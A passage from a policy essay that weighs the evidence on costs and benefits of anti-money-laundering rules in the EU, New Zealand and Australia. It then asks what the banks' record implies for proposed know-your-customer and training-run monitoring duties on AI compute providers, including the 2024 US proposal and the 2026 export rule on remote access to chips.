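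Much of the harm may also come from crimes that AML barely affects. The Australian government's analysis of its 2024 reforms (Office of Impact Analysis, 2024) cites an estimate that 25 per cent of criminal proceeds may need a professional launderer's help. If AML can affect only a quarter of the 4 trillion dollars of harm, the controls have to reduce that quarter by 20 per cent.

Higher laundering fees alone are unlikely to reduce the drug trade by 5 per cent. If each 1 per cent rise in the price of drugs reduces their use by 0.5 per cent, the fee increase that Reuter and Truman call a massive achievement would reduce drug use by about 0.6 per cent. Higher fees could reduce fraud more, because a fraudster like Cole may pay the fee on everything he takes. AML may also prevent some crime by helping to put offenders in prison. A 5 per cent reduction is therefore possible, but no one has shown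 that AML achieves it.

The calculation shows only how much AML would have to reduce the harm from crime to cover its cost. The same could be calculated for any policy; for example, spending 200 billion dollars on street lamps would also pay for itself if it reduced that harm by 5 per cent. Supporters of AML still have to show that it achieves the required reduction.

Some Australian evidence suggests that laundering makes criminal groups more dangerous. According to the country's Attorney-General's Department, groups that launder money do more than twice as much harm as groups that don't, and each year in which a group can launder raises the harm it causes by nearly 50 per cent. But large groups have more money to launder and would do more harm anyway. The government's analysis also found that stopping a group from laundering any money reduces the harm from its drug dealing by 33 per cent,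 but halving the amount it launders reduces that harm by only 3.3 per cent. If that is right, controls that only make laundering harder will achieve little.

### What the cost-benefit studies counted

Few people have tried to add up the costs and benefits. The attempts differ mainly in what they put in place of the missing figure for crime prevented:

| Policy | Estimated cost | Estimated benefit | Source of most of the benefit |
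|---|---|---|---|
| AML in an imaginary EU country of 10 million people, per year | €44.1 million | €0.47 million | Confiscations |
| New Zealand's extension to new professions, over ten years (revised) | NZ$0.8–1.1 billion | NZ$1.7 billion | Frozen assets times 3.3 in the original analysis |
| Australia's extension to new professions, over ten years | A$13.9 billion to businesses | Up to A$13.1 billion | Staying off the FATF's grey list |

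Ferwerda made the first of these estimates with data from ECOLEF, an EU-funded study of 27 member states. No country could supply every figure, so he adjusted the available ones to fit a single imaginary country. Its costs were 93 times the amount confiscated. Half of those costs come from the duties of banks and other private firms, and he based that amount on one Dutch estimate. Ferwerda notes that using a German estimate would have made the private firms' costs about four times as high, even though it covers only the financial sector. His best estimate for the cost of supervision is €14.3 million, but the national data ranged from €0.3 million to €112 million.

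The confiscation figure is just as weak. It comes from Bulgaria, Cyprus and Latvia. Ferwerda removed the share he attributed to people who had laundered their own proceeds, because a court might have taken that money for the original crime. By this rule, Cole's 3,000 dollars wouldn't count. The rule is sensible if AML contributed nothing to the conviction for the original crime, but bank records may have helped. Ferwerda also left out fines on banks, since the government gains what the banks lose, yet he counted confiscated money as a benefit even though it is also a transfer.

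Ferwerda's table lists five other benefits, including less crime and a safer financial sector, as "unknown". The ratio of 93 therefore compares nearly all the measurable costs with one minor benefit. He could not fill the gaps from earlier research, where he found 25 supposed effects of laundering on the economy and society but evidence for hardly any of them. Some of these effects were favourable, such as more credit and higher bank profits. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Impacts of money laundering and terrorism financing* (2024) includes the growth of the AML industry among laundering's potential benefits, although that growth is a cost to everyone outside the industry.

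### How two governments turned seizures into crime prevented

New Zealand and Australia both had to justify extending AML duties to lawyers, accountants, estate agents and some dealers in valuable goods. Extra seizures alone would not have justified the extension. The New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Regulatory Impact Statement* (2017) estimated that they would bring the government only NZ$57–97 million over ten years.

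The ministry nevertheless put the benefits at NZ$1.4–1.7 billion. It took the value of the assets it expected courts to freeze and multiplied this by 3.3, on the theory that criminals can't invest frozen assets in further crime. These benefits came to 84–98 per cent of the costs. The ministry had deliberately used its high cost estimates and excluded any benefits from deterrence, reduced social harm from drugs and the country's reputation.

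A later revision, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *AML/CFT Phase 2 costs and benefits reports*, lowered the expected costs, mainly because fewer businesses would have to comply, and raised the ratio of benefits to costs to "just over 1". The ministry added that the reform might prevent up to NZ$5 billion of other crime. In 2017 it had said it was reasonable to assume that AML deters three times as much laundering as it catches. Three times NZ$1.7 billion is about NZ$5 billion, so the new figure probably comes from that assumption rather than from a measurement of deterrence.

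Australia's Attorney-General's Department and a consultancy, Nous Group, used a similar method in 2024:

1. Australian authorities confiscate about A$132 million a year.
2. Nous assumed that 30 per cent of this, or A$40 million, was due to AML intelligence.
3. The reform would raise the share of economic activity open to monitoring from 5.67 to 16.55 per cent, an increase of 192 per cent. Nous assumed that confiscations due to AML would grow by the same percentage, which adds A$76 million a year.
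4. It multiplied this sum by three to estimate the crime that offenders could no longer finance, which gave A$228 million a year.

The 192 per cent figure is doubtful. Nearly all of it comes from real estate, and the statistics Nous used for that sector include rents, which the law doesn't cover. Property does matter to the police, since it made up 65 per cent of the assets the federal confiscation taskforce froze in 2022–23. But the taskforce found all that property without reports from estate agents, so it is unclear how much more it would find with those reports.

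The multiplier averages Dutch estimates of 1.1 to 1.25 for most crimes and Australian estimates of 4.6 to 11.9 for drug crime. The Australian estimates come from research by Michael McFadden, who was also the source of New Zealand's 3.3, so the two governments' results don't confirm each other.

The published ten-year value of the crime prevented, A$1.49 billion, is about five times the value of the extra confiscations, although the multiplier is only three. Nous allowed several years for the confiscations to build up, but apparently not for the prevention that depends on them. Applying the same build-up to both would reduce the A$1.49 billion to about A$0.9 billion.

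The department put the benefits for fighting crime at up to A$2.4 billion over ten years. About a fifth of this is confiscated money and recovered tax, which are transfers. Only the A$200–401 million for reduced drug harm is based on an estimate of the damage crime does. The A$401 million figure assumes that a fifth of the drug groups that launder solely through the newly covered professions would stop laundering altogether. The department says it doesn't know how likely this is.

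### The value of staying off the grey list

Most of Australia's estimated benefit, up to A$10.7 billion, comes from keeping foreign investment that the country might lose if the FATF put it on its grey list. In *Additional Comments from Senator Paul Scarr*, the opposition senator objects that the government's estimates of this benefit range from A$560 million to A$10.72 billion. He calculates that the reform has a net cost of about A$11.5 billion if the FATF would not have grey-listed Australia even without the reform.

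Avoiding the FATF's grey list benefits Australia, but that isn't evidence that the rules reduce crime. Complying with a useless rule would bring the same benefit if the FATF grey-listed countries that refused to adopt it. Some of the investment a grey-listed country loses goes to other countries, so the world loses less than that country does. Each government can therefore have a good reason to adopt a rule even if countries would collectively be better off without it.

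Even the highest benefit estimate is below the A$13.9 billion cost to businesses, and customers would bear another A$209 million. The cost figure is rough too, since only 57 of the nearly 90,000 businesses that the reform would bring under the law completed the survey. The department recommended the reform anyway. It scored each option from −10 to +10 on several criteria and gave the reform +10 for fighting crime, partly because it expected large benefits that it couldn't quantify. The Office of Impact Analysis' *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Regime (AML-CTF) Reforms* (2024) rates the quality of the department's analysis "exemplary", but the analysis still rests on untested assumptions.

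### The whole system and the last rule added

The Australian and New Zealand analyses cover an extension of AML, while Ferwerda's covers the whole system. Ferwerda also separates whether starting AML was a good idea from whether to continue it. Governments can't recover what they spent on writing laws and setting up financial intelligence units, so that spending matters only to the first question.

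A system can be worth having even if its newest rules are not. In this illustration, all figures are invented and in billions of dollars a year:

| Part of the system | Cost | Harm prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks and records | 40 | 140 | +100 |
| Monitoring and SARs | 120 | 90 | −30 |
| Extension to new professions | 40 | 10 | −30 |
| Whole system | 200 | 240 | +40 |

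Here, AML as a whole is worth its cost, even though most of the spending is wasted. Keeping only the identity checks and records would raise the net benefit from $40 billion to $100 billion, which a break-even calculation for the whole system would not show.

The effects of real rules are harder to separate because the rules depend on each other. Monitoring an account is less useful if the bank doesn't know who owns it. Checks at banks may achieve more if criminals can't avoid them by using a lawyer's client account. An extension can therefore make older rules work better even if it catches few people itself.

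Governments usually decide whether to change particular AML rules, not whether to abolish AML altogether. For example, doubling the American threshold for currency transaction reports would save banks roughly $100 million a year. To judge that change, the Treasury needs to know how much investigators would lose without those reports, not what AML as a whole is worth. The studies of deterrence are more useful for decisions like this than for deciding whether to abolish AML, because they mostly measure what happens when governments tighten the rules.

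### Spending the money on something else

A rule that prevents more harm than it costs can still be a poor choice. If 40 billion dollars of compliance prevents 50 billion dollars of harm, but the same sum spent on detectives or drug treatment would prevent 100 billion, governments should prefer the alternative. But they can't just move the money, because it belongs to the banks. If a government repealed a rule, the savings would go to the banks' shareholders and customers unless the government also raised a tax.

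Banks can more easily move their own employees to other anti-crime work. In the anti-scam centres of Hong Kong and Singapore, bank employees sit beside police officers and try to stop stolen money before it leaves the country. The Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime recommends that other countries copy these centres, include telephone companies and online platforms, and make the participants share responsibility for losses. A bank that has to bear part of a customer's loss has its own reason to stop the payment, even if no regulator counts its reports.

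If the building firm had noticed the fraud on the day it paid, such a centre could have let an officer ask Cole's bank to hold all 60,000 dollars before Cole wired most of it abroad. Under the ordinary system, the bank might file a SAR weeks later. The court eventually recovered 3,000 dollars in Cole's case.

The coalition praises the two centres but gives no results for them, and knowing how much money they stopped would not be enough to judge them. Suppose a centre stops 100 million dollars a year from reaching fraudsters. If the banks' own fraud teams would have stopped 40 million of it, and fraudsters recover another 30 million by deceiving more people, victims as a group are only 30 million better off. One would then compare that 30 million with the centre's cost and with what the same employees would have achieved by reviewing alerts instead.

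Anti-scam centres also can't replace the rest of AML. They work best when a victim notices the crime and calls quickly, but nobody calls to report a drug sale or a bribe that both sides wanted. They also need banks to know who holds each account, which AML rules require.

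## What the banking record implies for compute providers

Training a large AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. Many developers rent the chips from a compute provider, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Researchers have proposed that governments make these providers check on their customers, as banks must. The banks' record counts less against this idea if an illegal training run is easier to recognise than a laundered payment.

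### What researchers have proposed

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify any customer that uses more than a set amount of computing. It suggested starting at about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Above that level, a provider would verify the customer and its beneficial owners, ask what the computing was for and keep records. It would also report customers with certain warning signs, such as unclear funding or strong links to a country of concern.

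The scheme was meant to address two problems. US export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips but not from renting them, and the government had no reliable way to see who was developing the most powerful models.

Egan and Heim based their know-your-customer proposal for compute providers on banking rules, and they also drew warnings from banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports and more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim expected some AI developers to copy structuring, in which bank customers split a large transaction to avoid a report, by splitting a large project into parts that each fall below the compute threshold.

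*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes four roles for compute providers. They would protect models from theft (securers), store data on who used how much computing (record keepers), check that developers' reports to the government matched what the chips were doing (verifiers), and refuse or cut off customers who broke the rules (enforcers). Providers already guard their buildings and keep billing records, so verification and enforcement would change their work the most.

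### What a provider can see

A provider can measure how much computing a customer does without reading the customer's code or data, because it bills for each chip by the hour. It multiplies the number of chips by their speed, the hours they run and the share of their capacity in use.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as multiplications). Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent of capacity. That seems too high, because an H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so about 38,000 would be enough over the same period and at the same share of capacity. A provider could not overlook a customer using either number of chips.

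The provider can also make a good guess at the type of work. Large training runs keep the chips steadily busy, with regular traffic between them and little to the internet. Researchers trained software on data from over 3,000 jobs run on such chips, and it distinguished ten kinds of AI model with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that real data centres are more varied than this test, and that even a 5 per cent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. Classification is also harder when customers try to disguise their work.

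| Question | What the provider knows without reading code or data | How a customer could mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| How much computing? | An upper limit, from billing records | By splitting the work between providers |
| Training a model, or running a finished one? | A probable answer, from power use and network traffic | By changing the pattern, usually at some cost in speed |
| Who is the customer? | Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | With false documents |
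| Who owns the customer? | What the customer declares and public registers show | With shell companies |
| What is the model for? | What the customer declares | By lying |
| What can the model do? | A rough guess from the amount of computing | By training a more capable model with less computing |

Some newer chips could let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which data it used for training, while keeping everything else secret. Heim and colleagues think this could eventually answer more of these questions, but nobody has fully tested it in commercial use. For now, the same technology mostly makes it harder for providers to see what customers are doing.

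### What became of the American rule

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained certain large AI models (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, 2024). The proposal carried out a 2021 order on cyberattacks and parts of Biden's AI order, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

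This went much further than Egan and Heim's scheme in one respect, because it covered every foreign customer of an American provider, however little computing they rented. It also covered small providers. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) came from i2Coalition, a trade group of mostly small and medium-sized cloud, hosting and data-centre companies. The Record reported that cloud companies had already objected to the cost of identity checks and argued that skilled attackers would get past them with fake identities.

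The department does not appear to have finished the rule. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *Executive order for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers*, shows no step after the comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and AGORA's, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted. President Trump revoked one of the rule's two foundations, Biden's AI order, in January 2025, as Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* recounts. Trump's 2026 order gives the government access to advanced models only through a voluntary framework.

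The government has instead regulated providers through export controls on chips. Until November 2026, these controls did not cover renting access to chips, because the Commerce Department had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that remote access to computing was not an export, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The department now wants to stop companies from getting around the controls by using data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

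Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the new rule, which took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered, or with a parent company headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

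Computing counts as significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A customer renting that many would need about 12 years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore controls who may rent chips in bulk but does little to limit the size of model anyone else may train.

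Like banks, companies in the chip trade must now find out who owns their customers. Guidance from May 2026 confirms that a company with a Chinese parent needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever the company itself is, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises exporters and resellers to check each customer's corporate structure and headquarters.

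The US government has also borrowed the banks' term in a rule in the Federal Register (2026), under which some licences to send chips to China require the recipient to use "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep out unauthorised remote users. The recipient then screens its customers for the US government, which will presumably find it hard to inspect the screening. None of these rules makes a provider check whether an American developer has permission for a large training run.

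### The argument from the banks' failure

A pessimist could argue as follows:

1. Deputized banks stop little crime at high cost.
2. Governments would deputize compute providers in the same way.
3. Compute providers will therefore stop few violations at high cost.

The first premise is slightly too strong, because the studies that measure crime itself are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect. The pessimist can more safely argue that, after three decades, nobody has shown that making banks police money laundering is worth the cost. That is still a good reason to ask for more than an analogy before applying the same system to compute providers.

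The second premise is more doubtful. Even if governments gave providers the same duties as banks, in the same words, the task could be different. Banks struggle because launderers are rare among millions of customers and make payments that look ordinary, the duty to report depends on suspicion, and a launderer whom one bank rejects can try another. Compute providers face only some of these difficulties.

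### A thousand customers instead of a million

When offenders are rare, most flags are false alarms. In the example of the bank with a million customers, fewer than one flag in 100 was correct.

Suppose 1,000 customers each rent enough computing for a very large training run, and 10 of them are breaking the rules. A test that flags 90 per cent of violators and 1 per cent of everyone else, as the bank's software did, would flag 9 of the violators and about 10 of the 990 honest customers, so nearly half the flags would be correct.

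Much of this improvement comes from assuming that one customer in 100 is a violator, compared with one in 10,000 at the bank. Nobody knows the real share. If only one of the 1,000 customers were a violator, only about 8 per cent of flags would be correct. But there would still be just 11 flags, few enough to investigate each one thoroughly. The most expensive suspicious activity reports in the GAO's study of 11 banks cost $17,773 each. At that price, investigating 19 customers would cost about $340,000, less than 1 per cent of what it cost to train GPT-4.

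The advantage shrinks as the duty spreads. The numbers in this table are all illustrative, and the error rates stay the same throughout:

| Who is screened | Number | Violators | True flags | False flags | Share of flags correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large customers | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 48% |
| Medium-sized customers too | 50,000 | 50 | 45 | 500 | 8% |
| All cloud customers | 1 million | 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
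| Everyone who uses an AI model | 100 million | 1,000 | 900 | 1 million | 0.09% |

The error rates would probably get worse too. A training run on 40,000 chips is easy to spot, but a small one can look like scientific computing. A provider that rents out chips usually can't tell which model a customer is running, let alone whether somebody is asking that model for help with a crime.

Egan and Heim acknowledge, however, that some models that need little computing already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. Their scheme is too narrow to catch these models, and a government that extended the checks to cover them would face the same problem as the banks.

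A scheme can also come to cover more customers without anyone deciding to widen it. Egan and Heim reported that the computing used to train leading models was doubling every six to twelve months. At that rate, the largest runs grow 8 to 64 times larger in three years, and many more developers cross a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold would keep the number of customers small, but better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing, which is a reason to lower it. Egan and Heim therefore want the threshold reviewed regularly. It may be unwise to rely on such reviews, since Congress has left the threshold for currency transaction reports at $10,000 since 1970.

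### What makes a training run illegal

Cole's payment was illegal because the invoice was false, and his bank had no easy way to tell. A training run above a legal limit is illegal because of its size, which the provider already measures. If the law allows large runs once the developer has notified the government, the provider can ask for proof of notification. An honest customer can then clear up a false alarm in a day, whereas a bank employee who closes an alert is often guessing.

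This works only if the rule concerns something the provider can measure. The 2024 proposal would have required a report on any transaction that "results or could result" in a foreign customer training a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used" in cyberattacks, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*. Many large models that can write software might qualify. A provider worried about penalties would probably report every large foreign customer, just as banks file reports when in doubt.

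The 2026 export rule sets a precise threshold for computing, but a customer's ownership is harder to establish. Suppose a company called Larch, registered in Singapore, asks to rent 5,000 chips. Its parent is a Chinese company that conceals its ownership through two shell companies. The provider knows how many chips Larch uses, but can't learn from that who owns it. The banks' record on this problem is discouraging, since many firms in Findley and colleagues' experiment did not ask for proof of the beneficial owner.

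Egan and Heim hoped that the US register of company owners, due to open in January 2024, would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. The government has since eliminated most of that reporting (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). Even before that change, the register would have covered Larch only if the company had registered to do business in the United States. Egan and Heim also suggested that officials investigate some customers themselves, which is more promising because there are so few large customers.

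Cloud companies object that skilled customers will fake their identities. This is a strong objection to rules about ownership but a weaker one to a limit on the size of training runs. If nobody may train above the limit without permission, the provider can refuse an unauthorised run whatever name is on the contract.

### Whether customers can go elsewhere

A launderer needs only one careless bank and has thousands to try. Someone planning a very large training run, by contrast, needs tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, which few companies can offer. Egan and Heim add that customers who want that many chips usually have to reserve them in advance and negotiate with a sales team. Providers may already check whether these customers can pay.

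Larch could still split the work by training a model for about three weeks at one provider, saving the partly trained model and continuing at another. If it used four providers, each would see only a quarter of the 10²⁶ operations. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers measure how fast a customer uses computing as well as the total. To finish in 90 days, Larch would need about 38,000 chips at each provider, which would be enough to reveal the run. With 10,000 chips it would be less conspicuous, but the run would take 11 months. Splitting a training run thus takes more money or time than splitting a cash deposit, which requires little more than a second trip to the bank.

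Providers could compare their customer lists to catch a developer who uses several providers. US competition law may restrict this, but some methods let two companies find the names their lists share without revealing the rest. Comparing lists wouldn't help if the developer used a different shell company with each provider.

Developers can also move to a country with weaker rules or build their own data centres. Heim and colleagues propose an international body like the FATF, and suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that apply the rules. They concede that governments disagree more about the dangers of AI than about organised crime, and that some may offer lax rules to attract business. Countries might also adopt the rules without enforcing them well. Under the FATF, far more countries have passed satisfactory AML laws than apply them effectively.

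### The provider's interest in the sale

Compute providers are worse placed than banks on this point. Cole's account was worth little to his bank, but a very large training run can bring a provider tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. The provider receives that money directly, so the contract resembles the premium that made company-formation agents less careful in the field experiments.

Many providers also have a stake in the developers. Microsoft has a close partnership with OpenAI, as Amazon and Google have with Anthropic. Heim and colleagues warn that such partners have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because provider and developer both profit from rapid progress. They recommend outside scrutiny, a whistleblower scheme and rules to keep providers sufficiently independent of their customers.

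When a developer owns its data centres, as Google does, there is no independent gatekeeper. Making Google's cloud business report on Google's AI researchers would be like making a bank report its own directors. A scheme that relied on providers would be weakest for some of the companies that train the largest models, and the government would have to inspect those companies itself.

Egan and Heim see some goodwill in the industry because Microsoft has called for KYC checks on customers who train advanced models. But Gadinis and Mangels found that banks also embraced wider reporting duties, and many later neglected them. A company's support for a rule is weak evidence of how well it will follow the rule when a large contract is at stake.

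The second premise is therefore false for a simple limit on very large runs, where violations are easier to see and customers are easier to investigate. It is roughly true for rules about who owns a customer. The situation may be even worse than the pessimist thinks when the provider has a financial interest in the developer.

### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman thought that the law should use a gatekeeper only if penalties on the wrongdoers don't work. Penalties might work on a well-known American developer, because it has offices, assets and named executives, so the government can fine or prosecute it directly. The provider's main use is then to check what the developer reports. The case for deputizing providers is stronger when the customer is abroad or hides its identity, or when a model could do so much harm that a penalty afterwards would be useless.

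Compute providers easily meet his requirement that the gatekeeper lack enough reason of its own to stop the misconduct, for the same reasons that make them unreliable.

Compute providers do best on the ability to prevent misconduct. A provider can refuse to start a training run until it sees proof of permission, and it can cut the run off later. That makes it what Kraakman called a bouncer, whereas a bank that files a report after the money has left is only a whistleblower. Egan and Heim similarly point out that a government can't recall a chip after letting a company ship it to China, but a provider can switch off a chip it rents out. The provider loses this power when the developer buys its own chips or a thief copies a finished model.

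The cost of detection also seems reasonable for a thousand large customers, though nobody has measured it. Honest compute customers bear a different burden than bank customers, because their training methods and finished models are valuable secrets. Heim and colleagues want providers to report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, rather than send the government all their data. They also expect some foreign customers to avoid American providers that must report to the US government.

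### When one failure is too many

Partial success against money laundering is still worth something. If controls prevented a tenth of invoice frauds, there would be a tenth fewer victims. But if a limit on AI development stopped nine developers out of ten, it might still achieve little, because the tenth could complete a forbidden model and copy it as often as it liked.

In the illustration with 10 violators, each has a 90 per cent chance of being flagged. If those chances are independent, the chance of flagging all 10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of flagging them all, a provider would need a 99 per cent chance of flagging each one. Nothing in the AML record suggests that private firms can reach that level.

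Defenders of compute controls can reply that large training runs are few and long. If only two developers attempt a forbidden run, a provider with a 90 per cent chance of detecting each has an 81 per cent chance of stopping both. A long run also gives the provider many chances to notice it. Cole's money was gone in a day, but a training run might last 90 days, or about 13 weeks. If the provider has a 20 per cent chance of noticing the run each week, it has about a 95 per cent chance of noticing it before it ends.

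That calculation overstates detection because it treats each week as an independent chance to catch a violator. A disguise that gets past the software in March will probably get past it in April. If half the violators have a disguise that always works, the provider will catch only about 47 per cent of all violators, however long their runs last. Late detection is also of limited use because developers save copies of a model during training. A developer whose run is stopped after 80 per cent of the work may already have a dangerous model.

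The harm done when a provider fails to enforce a limit depends on what the limit is for. Export controls may succeed even if they only slow a rival down, and a duty to test models for dangerous abilities does some good if most developers comply. But a single violation could defeat a ban on training any model above a certain size. Some providers will fail to enforce such a ban, so anyone who proposes one needs to explain how it would cope with those failures.

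### How to avoid the banks' mistakes

A government that deputizes compute providers should record what their reports lead to from the beginning. The Justice Department has been unable to report how often banks' reports lead to convictions, and Congress did not ask for these figures until half a century after the Bank Secrecy Act. Compute providers might file dozens of reports a year, so an official could number each one and record whether it started an investigation, supported an existing one or proved to be a mistake. The official should also list violations discovered in other ways, because without them nobody can estimate the share of violations that the reports catch.

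The government could also introduce the duties gradually, which is no longer possible with AML. If half the providers, chosen at random, began a year before the others, researchers could compare the two groups. There may be too few providers for a reliable result, so a better option might be to fully check a random sample of customers just below the threshold and count the violations found.

Undercover requests would show whether providers do what their manuals require. Findley and colleagues learned more about banks by posing as customers than examiners could learn from reading policies, but their experiment ended with the banks' first replies. Officials could go further with compute providers by asking for 40,000 chips in the name of a shell company and negotiating until just before signing. They could place orders with two providers through companies that have the same hidden owner, to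 test whether anyone notices. They could also rent some chips and disguise a harmless training run as something else. If a provider noticed 15 of 20 such runs, its recall would be around 75 per cent, which is a rough estimate but better than any available for banks.

Compute providers' duty to police their customers should stay narrow. New Zealand and Australia could justify extending anti-money-laundering rules to lawyers and estate agents only by assuming large benefits. Each time the duty is extended to smaller cloud customers, it covers many more honest customers for each additional violator. A law could limit the duty to customers above a stated amount of computing and require a new vote to extend it.

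Narrow duties would also let the government take over the provider's hardest decisions. Banks have to judge whether a customer is suspicious, and they have done this poorly. With only about a thousand customers to check, the government could verify identities and owners itself and issue permits for very large runs. The provider would then measure computing use and refuse very large runs to anyone without a permit, as Heim and colleagues suggest it could for developers without the necessary approvals. The provider would still be deputized, but for a much simpler job. This arrangement would cost taxpayers more, and an agency that was slow to issue permits could delay legitimate research.

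Providers will need feedback on their reports. Banks seldom hear what became of a report, so they often train their software on their own employees' guesses. A government that receives a few dozen reports a year can tell each provider which of its reports were useful, at least once an investigation is over. It should also tell providers about new ways of disguising training runs, because the patterns that identify a run will change as chips and algorithms change.

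Penalties are the hardest part to get right. Egan and Heim are right that a rule without penalties invites neglect, as the years before the Bank of Boston case showed. But penalties that are too high lead to over-reporting, and in Takáts's "crying wolf" model, fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful. Politicians who fear a catastrophe from AI will be tempted to do the opposite and threaten providers with ruinous penalties for a single missed run. Providers would then report every large customer, and the scheme would no longer produce the short list of flags that makes it attractive.

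It would be better to penalise a provider for skipping a specific step, such as measuring how much computing a customer uses or asking for a permit, than for failing to be suspicious. An honest provider could then be sure it had complied, and a careless one could not protect itself by sending an extra report.
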